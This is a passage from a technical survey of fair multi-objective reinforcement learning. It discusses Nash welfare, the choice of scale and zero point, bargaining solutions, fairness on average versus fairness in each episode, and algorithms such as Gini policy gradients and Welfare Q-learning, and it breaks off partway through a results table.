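Fan and colleagues tested the effect of units in a simulated five-by-five grid where gold, gems and swords appear at random places and sometimes vanish. One agent maximised a weighted sum and another maximised Nash welfare, and the researchers counted what each gathered over 10,000 steps. When every item was worth 10, the Nash agent gathered a balanced mixture, while the weighted-sum agent tended to neglect swords. They then raised the value of a sword to 50, as an engineer might do to correct the neglect. The weighted-sum agent switched to gathering swords and ignored gems, while the Nash agent's mixture stayed roughly the same.

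A policy that maximises Nash welfare exactly is mathematically guaranteed to have this stability. The experiment adds evidence that a learned, approximate policy can have it too, but it tested only one small environment. The zero point was also unproblematic in this experiment because a score of zero meant that the agent had gathered none of that resource, whereas comfort ratings have no equally natural zero.

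### Zero and negative scores

Nash welfare multiplies everyone's scores, so a single zero makes the total zero, and scores of 10 and 0 rank no higher than scores of 1 and 0. The result can therefore depend heavily on an arbitrary choice of where the scale puts zero. In a loan experiment, Chen and Hooker assigned a utility of 0 to an unqualified applicant who gets a loan and 0.75 to a qualified applicant who gets one. On that scale, approving one unqualified applicant reduces the product for all applicants to zero.

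Negative scores cause a worse problem, because two negative scores have a positive product. Scores of −10 and −10 would give a product of 100, higher than policy B's 24. Fan and colleagues treat Nash welfare as undefined, or as minus infinity, when a score is negative, and consider only policies whose accumulated rewards are all non-negative. This restriction matters in their simulated taxi service, where picking up or dropping off a passenger in the wrong place deducts 10 points on every objective, so a policy that often makes these mistakes can easily end up below zero.

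To handle zeros, they add a small smoothing constant s to each score and maximise

log(v₁ + s) + … + log(vₙ + s)

The constant keeps the logarithms finite, but it also determines how heavily a zero is penalized. Suppose one customer has 10 and the other has 0. Raising the second customer to 1 would justify cutting the first to less than 0.01 if s = 0.001, but only to 4.5 if s = 1. A large constant also weakens the concern for balance, because adding it is equivalent to moving the zero of every objective. In the example, any s above 14 changes the selected policy from B to A.

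Smoothing makes the function slightly sensitive to units as well. Multiplying a score by 10 affects the ranking in the same way as dividing its smoothing constant, s, by 10. This hardly matters when the scores are much larger than s, but it matters when some are close to zero.

### Dividing by the best achievable score

A common remedy is to divide each score by the highest that any available policy achieves on that objective. In the example, the highest scores are 10 and 4.5, so A becomes (1, 0.22), B becomes (0.6, 0.89) and C becomes (0.45, 1). B now ranks first under all four welfare functions in the table. The unit no longer matters, because rating comfort out of 50 instead of 5 would multiply every comfort score by 10, including the highest, and leave the ratios unchanged.

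The drawback is that the ranking now depends on policies that nobody would choose. Suppose engineers discover policy E, which scores 0.1 and 18. Dividing the second score by 18 instead of 4.5 changes B's scores to (0.6, 0.22) and C's to (0.45, 0.25). Maximin now selects C instead of B, and the average selects A instead of B, although neither selects E. Nash welfare still selects B. Dividing by the best score also leaves each objective's zero point unchanged.

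Min-max normalisation sets both the unit and the zero. It subtracts an objective's lowest value and divides by the difference between its highest and lowest values. *FairDICE* (2025), which presents a method for learning fair policies from recorded data, uses a benchmark that normalises each objective's rewards with the minimum and maximum from the recordings. The method then maximises Nash welfare, which depends on the zero but doesn't need a common unit. A score of zero means doing as badly as the worst recorded step, so one unusually bad step in the dataset can change what counts as fair. The subtraction also happens at every step, so it changes the total reward more in long episodes than in short ones.

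### Gains from a disagreement point

In bargaining theory, the zero has a definite meaning. The parties negotiate over a set of possible outcomes, and if they fail to agree, each falls back on a score dᵢ. The list of these scores is the disagreement point. John Nash's 1950 solution selects the outcome that maximises the product of the gains,

(v₁ − d₁) × … × (vₙ − dₙ)

among outcomes that leave nobody below their fallback. Adding 10 to one party's scores also adds 10 to that party's fallback, so the gain doesn't change. The solution is therefore immune to changes of both unit and zero. Nash welfare is the special case in which every fallback is zero.

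In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) treats bargaining as multi-objective optimisation with a reference point, and notes that designers must specify the fallback but usually leave it implicit. The choice of fallback can change which policy is best. With fallbacks of 0 and 0, B is the best of the three policies. If another courier would bring the first customer 5 parcels anyway, the fallbacks are 5 and 0. C is then unacceptable to the first customer, and A beats B because its product of gains over the fallbacks is 5 × 1 = 5, compared with 1 × 4 = 4 for B. If instead the second customer has an alternative worth 3 parcels, A is unacceptable to that customer, and C beats B with a product of 4.5 × 1.5 = 6.75, compared with 6 × 1 = 6.

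In each case the customer with the better alternative gets more. This plausibly describes how people bargain, but it is a weak argument for fairness. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, object that an unfair starting point can lead to an unfair outcome even if the bargaining is rational. They also object to the invariance, which rests on an axiom that rules out comparing the sizes of different people's gains. Fairness arguably needs such comparisons. If the second customer's parcels contain medicine and do ten times as much good as the first customer's, Nash's solution treats the difference as a change of unit and selects the same policy as before.

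A fallback is even harder to identify when the objectives are criteria such as comfort, which are not parties that can leave a negotiation. Some researchers compute a fallback instead. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) describes a training method that first has the objectives compete until they reach an equilibrium, then uses their losses there as the disagreement point. Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019), in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, point out that such an equilibrium requires someone to divide the design choices among the objectives beforehand. For a car, someone would have to decide whether to assign the brake design to speed or to comfort.

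More directly, the user can state the worst acceptable value of each objective and use those limits as the disagreement point, which then openly expresses a preference. Binois and colleagues also describe this option. Under Nash's solution, a passenger who will not accept a comfort rating below 3 out of 5 then gets style C, for the same reason that the customer with 3 guaranteed parcels did.

### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

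The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, introduced earlier as giving everyone the same fraction of their best possible score, also has a version with a disagreement point. If bᵢ is the highest score party i could get without leaving anyone below their fallback, the solution makes the fraction

(vᵢ − dᵢ) / (bᵢ − dᵢ)

equal for all parties and as large as possible. Changes of unit and zero both cancel out of this fraction. If no available outcome makes the fractions equal, Binois and colleagues take the Pareto-optimal outcome with the highest minimum fraction.

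They warn that the solution depends strongly on the disagreement point. The standard choice in engineering is the nadir point, which combines the worst value of each objective among the Pareto-optimal outcomes. For A, B and C, it is (4.5, 1). Measuring from this point instead of from zero raises the company's use of A from 27 to 37 per cent of the time and lowers the second customer's average from 3.2 to 2.9.

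The main theoretical difference between the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and Nash's is how they respond to new options. Suppose the company can alternate between policies that score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7.5, 7.5), and all fallbacks are zero. Both solutions select 7.5 each. Then a new route makes (10, 7) possible. Nash's solution selects it, so the second customer loses half a parcel even though the company can now do more for that customer at every positive level of service to the first. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the company alternates between the new route and (0, 10), and both customers average about 7.7. This protects the second customer from the loss, but the solution depends on unused options, as policy E illustrated.

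The two solutions can also disagree without any new option. Garrido-Merchán considers two people dividing a pie, where the first person's utility equals their share and the second's is the square root of their share. If both start from nothing, the second person gets 33 per cent of the pie under Nash's solution and 38 per cent under Kalai-Smorodinsky. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) says that Nash's solution tends to react more strongly to bargaining advantages, and cites some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to Kalai-Smorodinsky. This evidence is more relevant to dividing goods between people than to trading speed against comfort.

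Chen and Hooker show that giving everyone the same fraction of their best score can be very wasteful. Suppose a company can either deliver 50 parcels each to two customers and none to a third, or deliver one parcel to the third and none to the others, and it cannot alternate between the two. The three fractions are then equal only if the company delivers nothing to anyone. Applying leximin to the fractions avoids this and serves the first two customers.

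None of this helps when the shape of the scale is arbitrary. Engineers can record fuel economy as kilometres per litre or litres per kilometre, and converting one into the other changes more than the unit and the zero point. Binois and colleagues found that taking the logarithm of one objective in a standard test problem moved the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to a different compromise. They propose replacing a design's score on each objective with a rank, based on the share of possible designs that it matches or beats. Any conversion that preserves order then leaves the solution unchanged. However, ranks depend on how the engineer samples the possible designs, and they discard the sizes of the differences between designs.

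### Relative improvement for groups that are harder to predict

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, apply the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to a single predictive model that serves several groups. Here each group is an objective, and they note that evaluation metrics could take the place of groups. A group's risk R is the model's average loss on that group. The method compares it with the risk R⁰ of a simple baseline, such as predicting the average income for everyone, and with the lowest risk R* that any available model could achieve for that group alone:

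relative improvement = (R⁰ − R) / (R⁰ − R*)

The fair model is the one whose lowest relative improvement is as high as possible. Han and colleagues show that several established criteria are also bargaining solutions and differ in their reference points.

| Criterion | What the model optimises | Reference point |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group risk | Smallest possible maximum of R | A loss of zero |
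| Worst-group gain (explained variance) | Largest possible minimum of R⁰ − R | The baseline |
| Worst-group regret | Smallest possible maximum of R − R* | Each group's own best model |
| Relative improvement | Largest possible minimum of (R⁰ − R) / (R⁰ − R*) | Both the baseline and the best model |

The choice makes a large difference when a model can learn much more about one group than another. Han and colleagues used 2018 census survey data to predict the incomes of full-time workers in North Dakota from age alone. Age was about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as those of white workers. Minimising the worst regret achieved 82 per cent of the possible improvement for non-white workers and −74 per cent for white workers, for whom the baseline was better. Maximising the worst relative improvement achieved 57 per cent for both groups.

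A rough calculation shows where the negative figure comes from. Suppose the possible improvement is 1 unit for white workers and 10 for non-white workers. The model that minimises regret falls short by 174 per cent of 1 unit for white workers, or about 1.7 units, and by 18 per cent of 10 units for non-white workers, or about 1.8 units. In absolute terms, it therefore treats the groups almost equally. Using relative improvement as the objective raises the gain for white workers from −0.74 to 0.57 units and reduces the gain for non-white workers from 8.2 to 5.7. Whether that is fairer depends on whether a unit of prediction error does the same harm in both groups. If it does, there is a good case for the absolute comparison.

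Relative improvement guarantees that no group ends up worse off than under the baseline, provided the baseline is one of the available models. The baseline's relative improvement is zero for every group, so the best achievable minimum cannot be negative. Minimising regret does not guarantee that every group does at least as well as under the baseline. With more than two groups, no solution can be Pareto optimal, treat the groups equally, be unaffected by changes of scale and fully protect groups from losing when new options are added. In that case, Han and colleagues use the leximin version, which weakens the protection against such losses.

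Unequal predictability seems to be common. Across 400 combinations of state, grouping by race or sex, and a single predictive feature, the possible improvement differed between groups by more than a factor of two in 26 per cent of combinations and was nearly equal in 27 per cent. Models with more features can narrow the gap. In North Dakota, using four features instead of age alone reduced the difference between the racial groups from about tenfold to about threefold.

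The fraction still depends on both reference points, the ceiling and the baseline. A low ceiling may reflect the features the designers collected rather than the group itself. If survey questions reveal little about one group's incomes, the model can achieve most of the possible improvement for that group even though the possible improvement is very small. The baseline matters just as much, and Han and colleagues say changing it defines a different bargaining problem. They recommend a simple prediction that uses no information about individuals, though they also allow an existing system that uses less information. Suppose two groups would each have a loss of 10 under the simple prediction and could each reach zero, but an existing system has already cut the first group's loss to 2 and left the second's at 10. Closing half of each gap from the simple prediction leaves both groups with a loss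 of 5. Closing half of each gap from the existing system leaves losses of 1 and 5, so the first group keeps its advantage even though both groups have the same relative improvement.

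## Fair on average or fair each time

A policy's return usually varies from one episode to the next, either because of chance events or because the policy itself randomises. The designer must then decide whether to average the returns before or after applying the welfare function. If G is the list of returns from one episode and E means the average over episodes, the two options are:

- W(E[G]), the welfare of average returns
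- E[W(G)], the average welfare

Reinforcement learning researchers call these the scalarised expected return and the expected scalarised return. Economists speak of ex-ante and ex-post fairness, meaning fairness judged before and after the random outcome is known.

Fan and colleagues illustrate the difference with two users. One policy gives them returns of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. Its average returns are (0.5, 0.5), which have a Nash welfare of 0.5, but the Nash welfare of every episode is zero, so the average welfare is also zero. Another policy gives both users slightly less than 0.5 every time and therefore scores just under 0.5 on both measures. The first policy thus ranks higher by the welfare of average returns but lower by average welfare.

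The coin does worse on average welfare for a general reason. A welfare function is concave if mixing two lists of scores, x and y, never produces less welfare than the same mixture of their separate welfares:

W(qx + (1 − q)y) ≥ qW(x) + (1 − q)W(y), for any q between 0 and 1

Utilitarian, Nash, maximin and generalised Gini welfare are all concave when scores are not negative. For maximin this is easy to check. Every score in the mixture is at least q times the lowest score in x plus (1 − q) times the lowest in y, so the lowest score in the mixture is too. Jensen's inequality extends the rule from two lists to any random return:

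E[W(G)] ≤ W(E[G])

The two sides are always equal for utilitarian welfare. They are also equal for any policy that has the same return in every episode.

### A taxi with three routes

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) describes a robot taxi with three time intervals left before it must recharge. A ride takes one interval, and so does the drive from the taxi's home district to the other district. The taxi can give three rides at home, one ride in each district, or two rides in the other district, for returns of (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2).

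No weighted sum selects one ride in each district, because a mixture of the other two routes beats it.

The company can create such a mixture by choosing randomly between the two extreme routes. If it stays at home 40 per cent of the time and goes to the other district 60 per cent of the time, the average returns are (1.2, 1.2). This is better for both districts than (1, 1), but each episode serves only one district.

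| Policy | Average returns | Nash welfare of average returns | Average Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rides at home | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| One ride in each district | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Two rides in the other district | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice, 40/60 | (1.2, 1.2) | 1.20 | 0 |
| Random choice, 50/50 | (1.5, 1) | 1.22 | 0 |

Average welfare does not always penalise lopsided episodes this heavily. Under generalised Gini welfare with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, three rides at home score 1, the same as one ride in each district.

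The choice of formula also matters more for average welfare. Nash welfare and the sum of logarithms always rank fixed outcomes identically, but they can disagree when outcomes are random. Suppose one policy gives both users 1 or both users 9, with equal probability, and another always gives both users 4. The gamble has the higher average Nash welfare (5 versus 4) but the lower average sum of logarithms (2.20 versus 2.77). The two users are equal in every case, so the disagreement is entirely about risk. Fan and colleagues define their goal as average Nash welfare but maximise the sum of logarithms in their experiments, treating the two as equivalent. Peng and colleagues also switch to logarithms, but their test environments contain no chance events, which makes the change much safer.

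### Randomising, starting states and memory

With a single reward, there is normally a best policy that never randomises, ignores the past and works from every starting state. *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this no longer holds when the goal is the welfare of average returns. In its simplest example, an agent repeatedly chooses which of two beneficiaries receives a reward of 1, and the goal is maximin welfare. A policy that ignores the past and never randomises serves the same beneficiary forever, so the best policy without memory picks each beneficiary with equal probability at every step.

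If each step's reward counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. The coin gives each beneficiary 5 on average, but the worse-off one gets only about 4.1 in a typical episode. Strict alternation gives 5.26 to whoever goes first and 4.74 to the other. A policy with memory can do better by always serving whoever has received less so far, which shrinks the gap towards zero and gives both 5 in every episode. Memory removes the conflict between the two measures here, but not in the taxi example, where episodes are too short for the taxi to compensate the district it neglected.

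Randomising is not always best, even on average. Cousins and colleagues add a third option that gives both beneficiaries 2/3 at every step. A coin flip gives each only 1/2 per step, so the best policy always chooses the third option. Neither beneficiary would choose it if they controlled the agent, so letting them take turns would miss the best policy.

The best policy can also depend on the starting state. Suppose the first beneficiary starts with a bonus of 3, and the repeated choice begins one step later, when the remaining rewards total 9. The agent should then serve the first beneficiary with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, so that both average 6. A fair coin would give them averages of 7.5 and 4.5. If the second beneficiary gets the bonus instead, the probabilities should be reversed. The agent faces the same choice in both cases, so an observer cannot judge a single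 action without knowing the whole policy and the starting state. Cousins and colleagues therefore assess learning systems by the policies they produce, not by their individual actions.

A randomised policy that remembers only the starting state can always maximise the welfare of average returns. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer showed this in 2020, and Cousins and colleagues restate it. The result holds because average returns depend only on how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A randomised policy without memory can match any frequencies that a policy with memory achieves.

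Another example from Fan and colleagues shows how average welfare differs from the welfare of average returns. One of n users, chosen at random, first receives a reward of 1. The agent then gives 1 to every user except one. An agent that remembers who was lucky can leave that user out, so everyone ends with 1 and Nash welfare is 1. An agent without memory leaves out the right user with probability 1/n. Otherwise somebody ends with nothing and Nash welfare is 0, so its average Nash welfare is 1/n, or 0.1 with ten users. But if it chooses whom to leave out with equal probability, every user still averages 1. The welfare of average returns is then 1 with or without memory, even though, with ten users, the agent without memory leaves somebody with nothing in 90 per cent of episodes.

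In their paper on learning sets of fair policies, Siddique and colleagues show how ignoring past rewards can mislead an agent. The agent has already collected (10, 0) and can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). With Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2, (5, 5) scores 5 and (0, 10) scores 2 if the agent counts only future rewards. If it also counts past rewards, adding (0, 10) gives a total of (10, 10), which scores 10, while adding (5, 5) gives (15, 5), which scores 7.

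Peng and colleagues prove that, to maximise average welfare, an agent needs to know only its current state, the rewards it has collected and the time remaining. After one ride at home, for example, the taxi should leave if it has two intervals left, but with only one left it would arrive too late to give a ride. An agent with this information never needs to randomise. The welfare of average returns can therefore require a coin but no memory beyond the starting state, while average welfare can require memory but no coin. (Average welfare is also generally harder to compute.)

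### How far the two measures can diverge

*Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026) studies the difference between being fair on average and being fair each time when decisions are irrevocable. A decision-maker divides one unit of a resource among n people who arrive one at a time, and must fix each person's share on arrival. Person i gets a value of aᵢXᵢ, where aᵢ is their share and Xᵢ is the value of the whole unit to them. The decision-maker knows how likely each future value is, but a hypothetical "prophet" knows all the values in advance. The table shows what fraction of the prophet's welfare the decision-maker can guarantee under alpha-fairness, written in its power-mean form.

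| Alpha | Welfare of average returns | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | At least 0.193 |
| 1 (Nash) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Above 1 | 1/2 | 1/n |

With 100 people and any alpha above 1, the decision-maker can guarantee half of the prophet's result when the goal is the welfare of average returns, but only 1 per cent when the goal is average welfare. An equal split already achieves that 1 per cent. For such alpha, welfare depends mostly on whoever ends up worst off. Someone with a low value needs a large share to avoid being worst off, and the decision-maker cannot tell whether a person with an even lower value will arrive later.

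At alpha = 1 the order reverses. The Nash welfare of one episode depends on the product of all the shares times the product of all the values. The decision-maker cannot change the values, so an equal split is best whatever they turn out to be, and the prophet has no advantage. When welfare is measured on average returns instead, the prophet can gain by giving people the resource in episodes when they value it unusually highly.

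These fractions measure how much the decision-maker loses under each goal by not knowing the future, so they do not show which goal is fairer. The guarantee for average returns depends on knowing the probabilities. If the decision-maker has only a finite number of past samples to learn from, this guarantee too falls to 1/n for any alpha above 1.

### Which measure is fair?

Fan and colleagues choose average welfare because they do not want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025) take the same view in *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-agent Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return*. They argue that a fleet delivering scarce supplies to several types of household should give each type the same proportion of the supplies on every run. In another of their examples, two agents can either get (5, 5) every time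 or coordinate to get (0, 11) or (11, 0) with equal probability. Coordinating raises both averages to 5.5, but in every run one of the objectives gets nothing.

Chouaki and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can select a policy that is worse on average for some objectives and better for none. In a numerical version of their example, one policy always returns (10, 10), while another returns (0, 20) or (20, 0.2) with equal probability. The second policy's average return is (10, 10.1), but its average Nash welfare is only 1, compared with 10 for the first, so their approach selects the first.

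Certainty seems well worth a loss of 0.1, but the loss can be much larger. Average Nash welfare is also higher for (1, 1) every time than for a coin toss between (100, 0) and (0, 100), although the coin toss gives each user 50 on average. If both users care only about their long-run totals, both would choose the coin toss, and it is hard to see who would benefit if the system refused it.

In their paper on steering an already trained policy, Siddique and colleagues go further and argue that only the welfare of average returns guarantees fair treatment. They write that average welfare "cannot theoretically ensure fairness" because the welfare function is nonlinear. This argument is weak, because nonlinearity explains why the two measures differ but not which one is right. By Jensen's inequality, the welfare of average returns is always at least as high as average welfare, so a high average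 welfare guarantees a high welfare of average returns. The reverse isn't true, since the coin toss between (100, 0) and (0, 100) has a Nash welfare of 50 on average returns but zero in every episode.

A better argument for their position concerns persistent disadvantage. Suppose one policy returns (10, 5) every time, and another returns (10, 5) or (5, 10) with equal chances. Every episode has a Nash welfare of 7.07, so the policies have the same average welfare, even though the first always favours the same user. The welfare of average returns is 7.07 for the first policy and 7.5 for the second. A designer who wants to prevent persistent disadvantage therefore has a good reason to look at average returns.

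Siddique and colleagues' method does not consistently follow their own principle. It rewards each action by how much that action raises the welfare of the totals collected so far. Over an episode, these increases add up to the welfare of the final totals, so the method trains policies to maximize average welfare. In one of their tests, however, they score the policies by averaging the returns first and then computing the welfare of that average. By Jensen's inequality, average welfare is a lower bound on the welfare of average returns, but maximizing one does not necessarily lead to the same policy as maximizing the other.

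Average welfare doesn't guarantee that every episode is fair, since an average of 5 could come from welfare of 10 in half the episodes and 0 in the rest. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), a paper on where to place public facilities, separates an average over outcomes from a requirement that every possible outcome must meet. Randomising doesn't help meet the stricter requirement, according to *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026). It does help with averages. If every item has an equal chance of going to each person, nobody expects to prefer someone else's share, though the actual shares may be very unequal.

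*Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) gives an extreme example in which one allocation is free of envy on average, but the probability that nobody envies anyone once the outcome is drawn is only 0.0099. Another allocation has envy on average, but there is a 0.99 probability that its outcome leaves nobody envious. Some researchers therefore look for lotteries that are exactly fair on average and also meet a somewhat weaker standard in every outcome.

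### One-off and repeated decisions

The case for requiring fairness each time is strongest when a decision happens only once. *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations* (2026) recommends this standard for disaster relief and fairness on average for food banks, whose recipients return regularly. A family that gets no water after an earthquake gains nothing from having had a fair chance, whereas a pantry that receives little one week can receive more the next.

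Repeating a decision evens out individual outcomes only if the same people come back often enough. Suppose a coin toss decides each day which of two customers gets a delivery. After ten days, there is about a one-in-three chance that one of them has had three deliveries or fewer. If an objective represents a district or a demographic group, the group's average can also even out over time while the individuals who lost never return.

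A designer can compromise between the two measures. *AETDICE* (2026), which presents a method for learning from recorded data, tests such a compromise in a navigation task where three objectives each reward the agent for being near a different place. The policy trained on the welfare of average returns had higher average returns than the one trained on average welfare, but its returns varied much more between episodes. A policy trained on an adjustable goal between the two kept part of the higher return while limiting the variation.

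The choice also depends on what counts as an episode. Fan and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that buys desserts for a household whose members have different favourites. Buying each person's favourite in turn is fair only on average if an episode is one week's shopping, but it can be fair in every episode if an episode is a year. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a third option, which applies the welfare function at every step and then adds up the results. Under this option, a delivery van that serves one customer at a time has a Nash welfare of zero at every step, however evenly it divides the day among customers.

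## Learning a policy that maximises a fair welfare function

Once a designer has chosen a welfare function and decided whether to average before or after applying it, the system must then find a policy that scores well. This is difficult with ordinary reinforcement learning, because most of its algorithms rely on an equation that does not hold for a fair welfare function.

### Why the Bellman equation breaks

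The Bellman equation defines the value of a state s as the highest total reward the agent can still expect from there. Leaving out discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, it reads

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [r(s, a) + the average of V(s′)]

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The agent can plan one step at a time because the rewards it has already collected add the same amount to every option, so they can't change which option is best.

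This is no longer true when the goal is to maximise the welfare of the total rewards, because W(past + future) generally differs from W(past) + W(future). The rewards already collected can therefore change which option is best, as they did for the agent that started with (10, 0) in the previous section.

Peng and colleagues repair the equation for average welfare by adding the collected rewards R and the remaining time t to the state:

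V(s, R, t) = the maximum over a of the average of V(s′, R + r(s, a), t − 1)

V(s, R, 0) = W(R)

The welfare function now applies only once, to the final totals. However, the agent needs a separate value for every list of totals it might have collected. Peng and colleagues round the totals to a grid to limit the number of lists, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of objectives. With 100 steps and a grid spacing of 1, each state can have about 10,000 different lists for two objectives and about 10 billion for five.

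### Why average Nash welfare is hard to maximise

Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always come arbitrarily close to the highest average Nash welfare. Their proof shows that dividing indivisible goods, a problem already known to be hard, is a special case.

Suppose several people are to share a set of indivisible items, and each person's score is the sum of the values they place on the items they receive. The proof turns this into a learning environment with one state per item. In each state the agent chooses who gets the item, and that person's score rises by the item's value to them. The episode ends after the last item, so the best policy gives the best division. Earlier work had shown that even getting within a certain constant factor of the best division is NP-hard, so getting within that factor of the best policy is NP-hard too. The environment is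 deterministic, so the difficulty does not come from uncertainty about the future.

Peng and colleagues' method is consistent with this result because it is efficient only when the number of objectives is small and fixed, while the hardness proof allows any number of people.

The problem becomes tractable if the goal is the Nash welfare of average returns. A policy that gives an item to each of two people half the time provides each with half its value on average, so the items behave as if they were divisible. More generally, if d(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, the average return on objective k is

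Jₖ = the sum over all s and a of d(s, a) × rₖ(s, a)

The frequencies must also satisfy linear constraints, which ensure that the agent leaves each state as often as it enters it. Maximising a concave welfare function under linear constraints is a standard problem with efficient solution methods. For maximin welfare it is a linear programme, which *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) gives in full. However, solving the problem directly requires knowing the rewards and how the environment responds to each action, both of which a learning agent has to discover.

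### The Gini policy gradient

In 2020, Siddique and colleagues introduced a way to learn policies that maximise the generalised Gini welfare of average returns. They adapted policy gradient methods, which represent the policy as a neural network and repeatedly adjust its parameters to increase the return. Their version repeats four steps:

1. A second network, the critic, estimates the average return on each objective from the starting states.
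2. The algorithm sorts these estimates and assigns the largest Gini weight to the lowest.
3. It calculates which change in the parameters would raise each objective, and combines these changes using the assigned weights.
4. It changes the parameters slightly in the combined direction.

If J₍₁₎ is the lowest average return and J₍ₙ₎ the highest, the combined direction is

w₁∇J₍₁₎ + w₂∇J₍₂₎ + … + wₙ∇J₍ₙ₎

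where ∇ denotes the direction that raises a return fastest. For example, suppose two customers have estimated returns of 8 and 2, and the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. A change that costs the first customer 1.5 and gives the second 1 raises welfare by 2/3 − 1/2, or 1/6, so the algorithm favours it. If the second customer later overtakes the first, the weights swap. The method is thus a weighted sum whose weights follow whoever is currently worst off, which the delivery company's engineers had tried to achieve by hand.

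Siddique and colleagues also adapted the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Their version estimates a list of rewards for each action and picks the action whose list has the highest Gini welfare. It applies the welfare function before averaging over the possible next states, so it maximises a lower bound on the intended goal. The policy gradient method maximises that goal directly and can also learn a randomised policy.

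The best policy can also depend on the starting state. Siddique and colleagues prove that it does not if the agent maximises its long-run average reward per step and no early choice can trap it in one part of the environment. Most algorithms discount future rewards instead, but the resulting loss in welfare shrinks to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. At a simulated junction, discount factors of 0.99 and 0.99999 gave very similar results.

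They tested Gini versions of DQN and of two policy gradient algorithms, A2C and PPO, against the standard versions. Each Gini weight was half the one before it. With 16 objectives, the worst-off objective has half the total weight and the four worst-off have 94 per cent of it, which is close to leximin.

- **Two species.** The agent managed sea otters and abalone for ten simulated years, using measures such as introducing otters or preventing poaching. The standard algorithms achieved higher total densities, but the Gini versions kept the two species more balanced and the scarcer one more abundant. The pattern was similar when each weight was a tenth of the one before it.
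- **Four roads.** The agent controlled the traffic lights at a busy junction. The Gini versions had longer average waits than the standard ones but spread the waiting more evenly between roads. All of them had shorter average waits than lights on a fixed cycle. PPO's Gini version also had a much higher Gini score than standard PPO when traffic varied with the time of day.
- **Sixteen hosts.** The agent divided bandwidth between computers on a shared network. DQN was not part of this test. The Gini versions of A2C and PPO gave the hosts more equal bandwidth, but less on average.

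Siddique and colleagues describe the loss in average performance as limited, and show it in graphs without giving numbers. The loss was 1.5 per cent in Weng's earlier junction test, but much larger in a later test with crops.

### Welfare Q-learning

Fan and colleagues designed Welfare Q-learning to maximise average welfare. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table with one number for each action in each state, an estimate of the total future reward. Welfare Q-learning stores a list instead, with one number per objective, and keeps a running total of the rewards collected in the current episode. At each step, the agent does the following:

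1. It adds the running total to each available action's stored list, and takes the action whose sum has the highest welfare. Occasionally it acts at random in order to explore.
2. It observes the reward and the next state, and finds the stored list with the highest welfare there, ignoring the running total.
3. It moves the stored list for the action it took towards the reward plus that next list.
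4. It adds the reward to the running total.

The taxi with three routes shows how the running total helps. Suppose the table accounts for the time left, and a tiny smoothing constant breaks ties between scores of zero. After one ride at home, staying would add (2, 0) and leaving would add (0, 1). Considered alone, (2, 0) is better, so the table lists (3, 0) as the result of starting with a ride at home. After the taxi takes that ride, its running total is (1, 0). Staying would now bring the total to (3, 0) and leaving would bring it to (1, 1), so the taxi leaves and ends with the balanced result instead of the lopsided one listed in the table.

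This doesn't always work, because the table stores only one future for each action. Suppose an agent has collected (10, 0) and can choose between two doors. The first lets it pick (1, 1) or (0, 10), and the second gives it (0, 2). The table lists (1, 1) for the first door, because that has the higher welfare for an agent that has collected nothing. The agent therefore compares totals of (11, 1) and (10, 2), chooses the second door and misses the chance to reach (10, 10). The recursion of Peng and colleagues avoids this mistake by keeping a separate value for each running total.

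Fan and colleagues also present a proof that the table always converges, but their proof relies on an update bringing any two tables closer together, which isn't always true. Suppose the next state offers (4, 1) and (1, 4), which have equal Nash welfare. A tiny change in either list determines which one the update uses, so two almost identical tables can differ by about 3 on each objective after the update. The method may still converge in many environments, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

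In their experiments, Fan and colleagues compared Welfare Q-learning with three baselines:

- a weighted sum, with the weights that gave the highest Nash welfare
- a mixture of policies that each served one objective, with the best interval for switching between them
- the same table as Welfare Q-learning, but without the running total

In the taxi test, each objective was a pair of pick-up and drop-off points, and the taxi could carry only one passenger at a time. Welfare Q-learning had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total reward. The weighted sum had the highest total reward but the lowest Nash welfare, because no choice of weights led the taxi to serve every pair. The mixture came close to Welfare Q-learning after a search set it to switch every 227 steps. Using the table without the running total lowered both Nash welfare and total reward, which is good evidence that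 keeping the running total helped.

Welfare Q-learning also had the highest Nash welfare in the task of gathering gold, gems and swords. The mixture's total was similar but less balanced, because an agent that concentrates on one resource at a time passes by others nearby. In the taxi test, learning slowed as the number of objectives increased, possibly because the table was larger.

Peng and colleagues later ran a taxi test with 100-step episodes. Their own method, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), solves the repaired recursion on a grid. The table shows average Nash welfare over ten runs.

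| Objectives | RAVI | Welfare Q-learning | Mixture, learned | Mixture, computed from a model | Weighted sum, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 5.34 | 5.14 | 6.41 | 0 |
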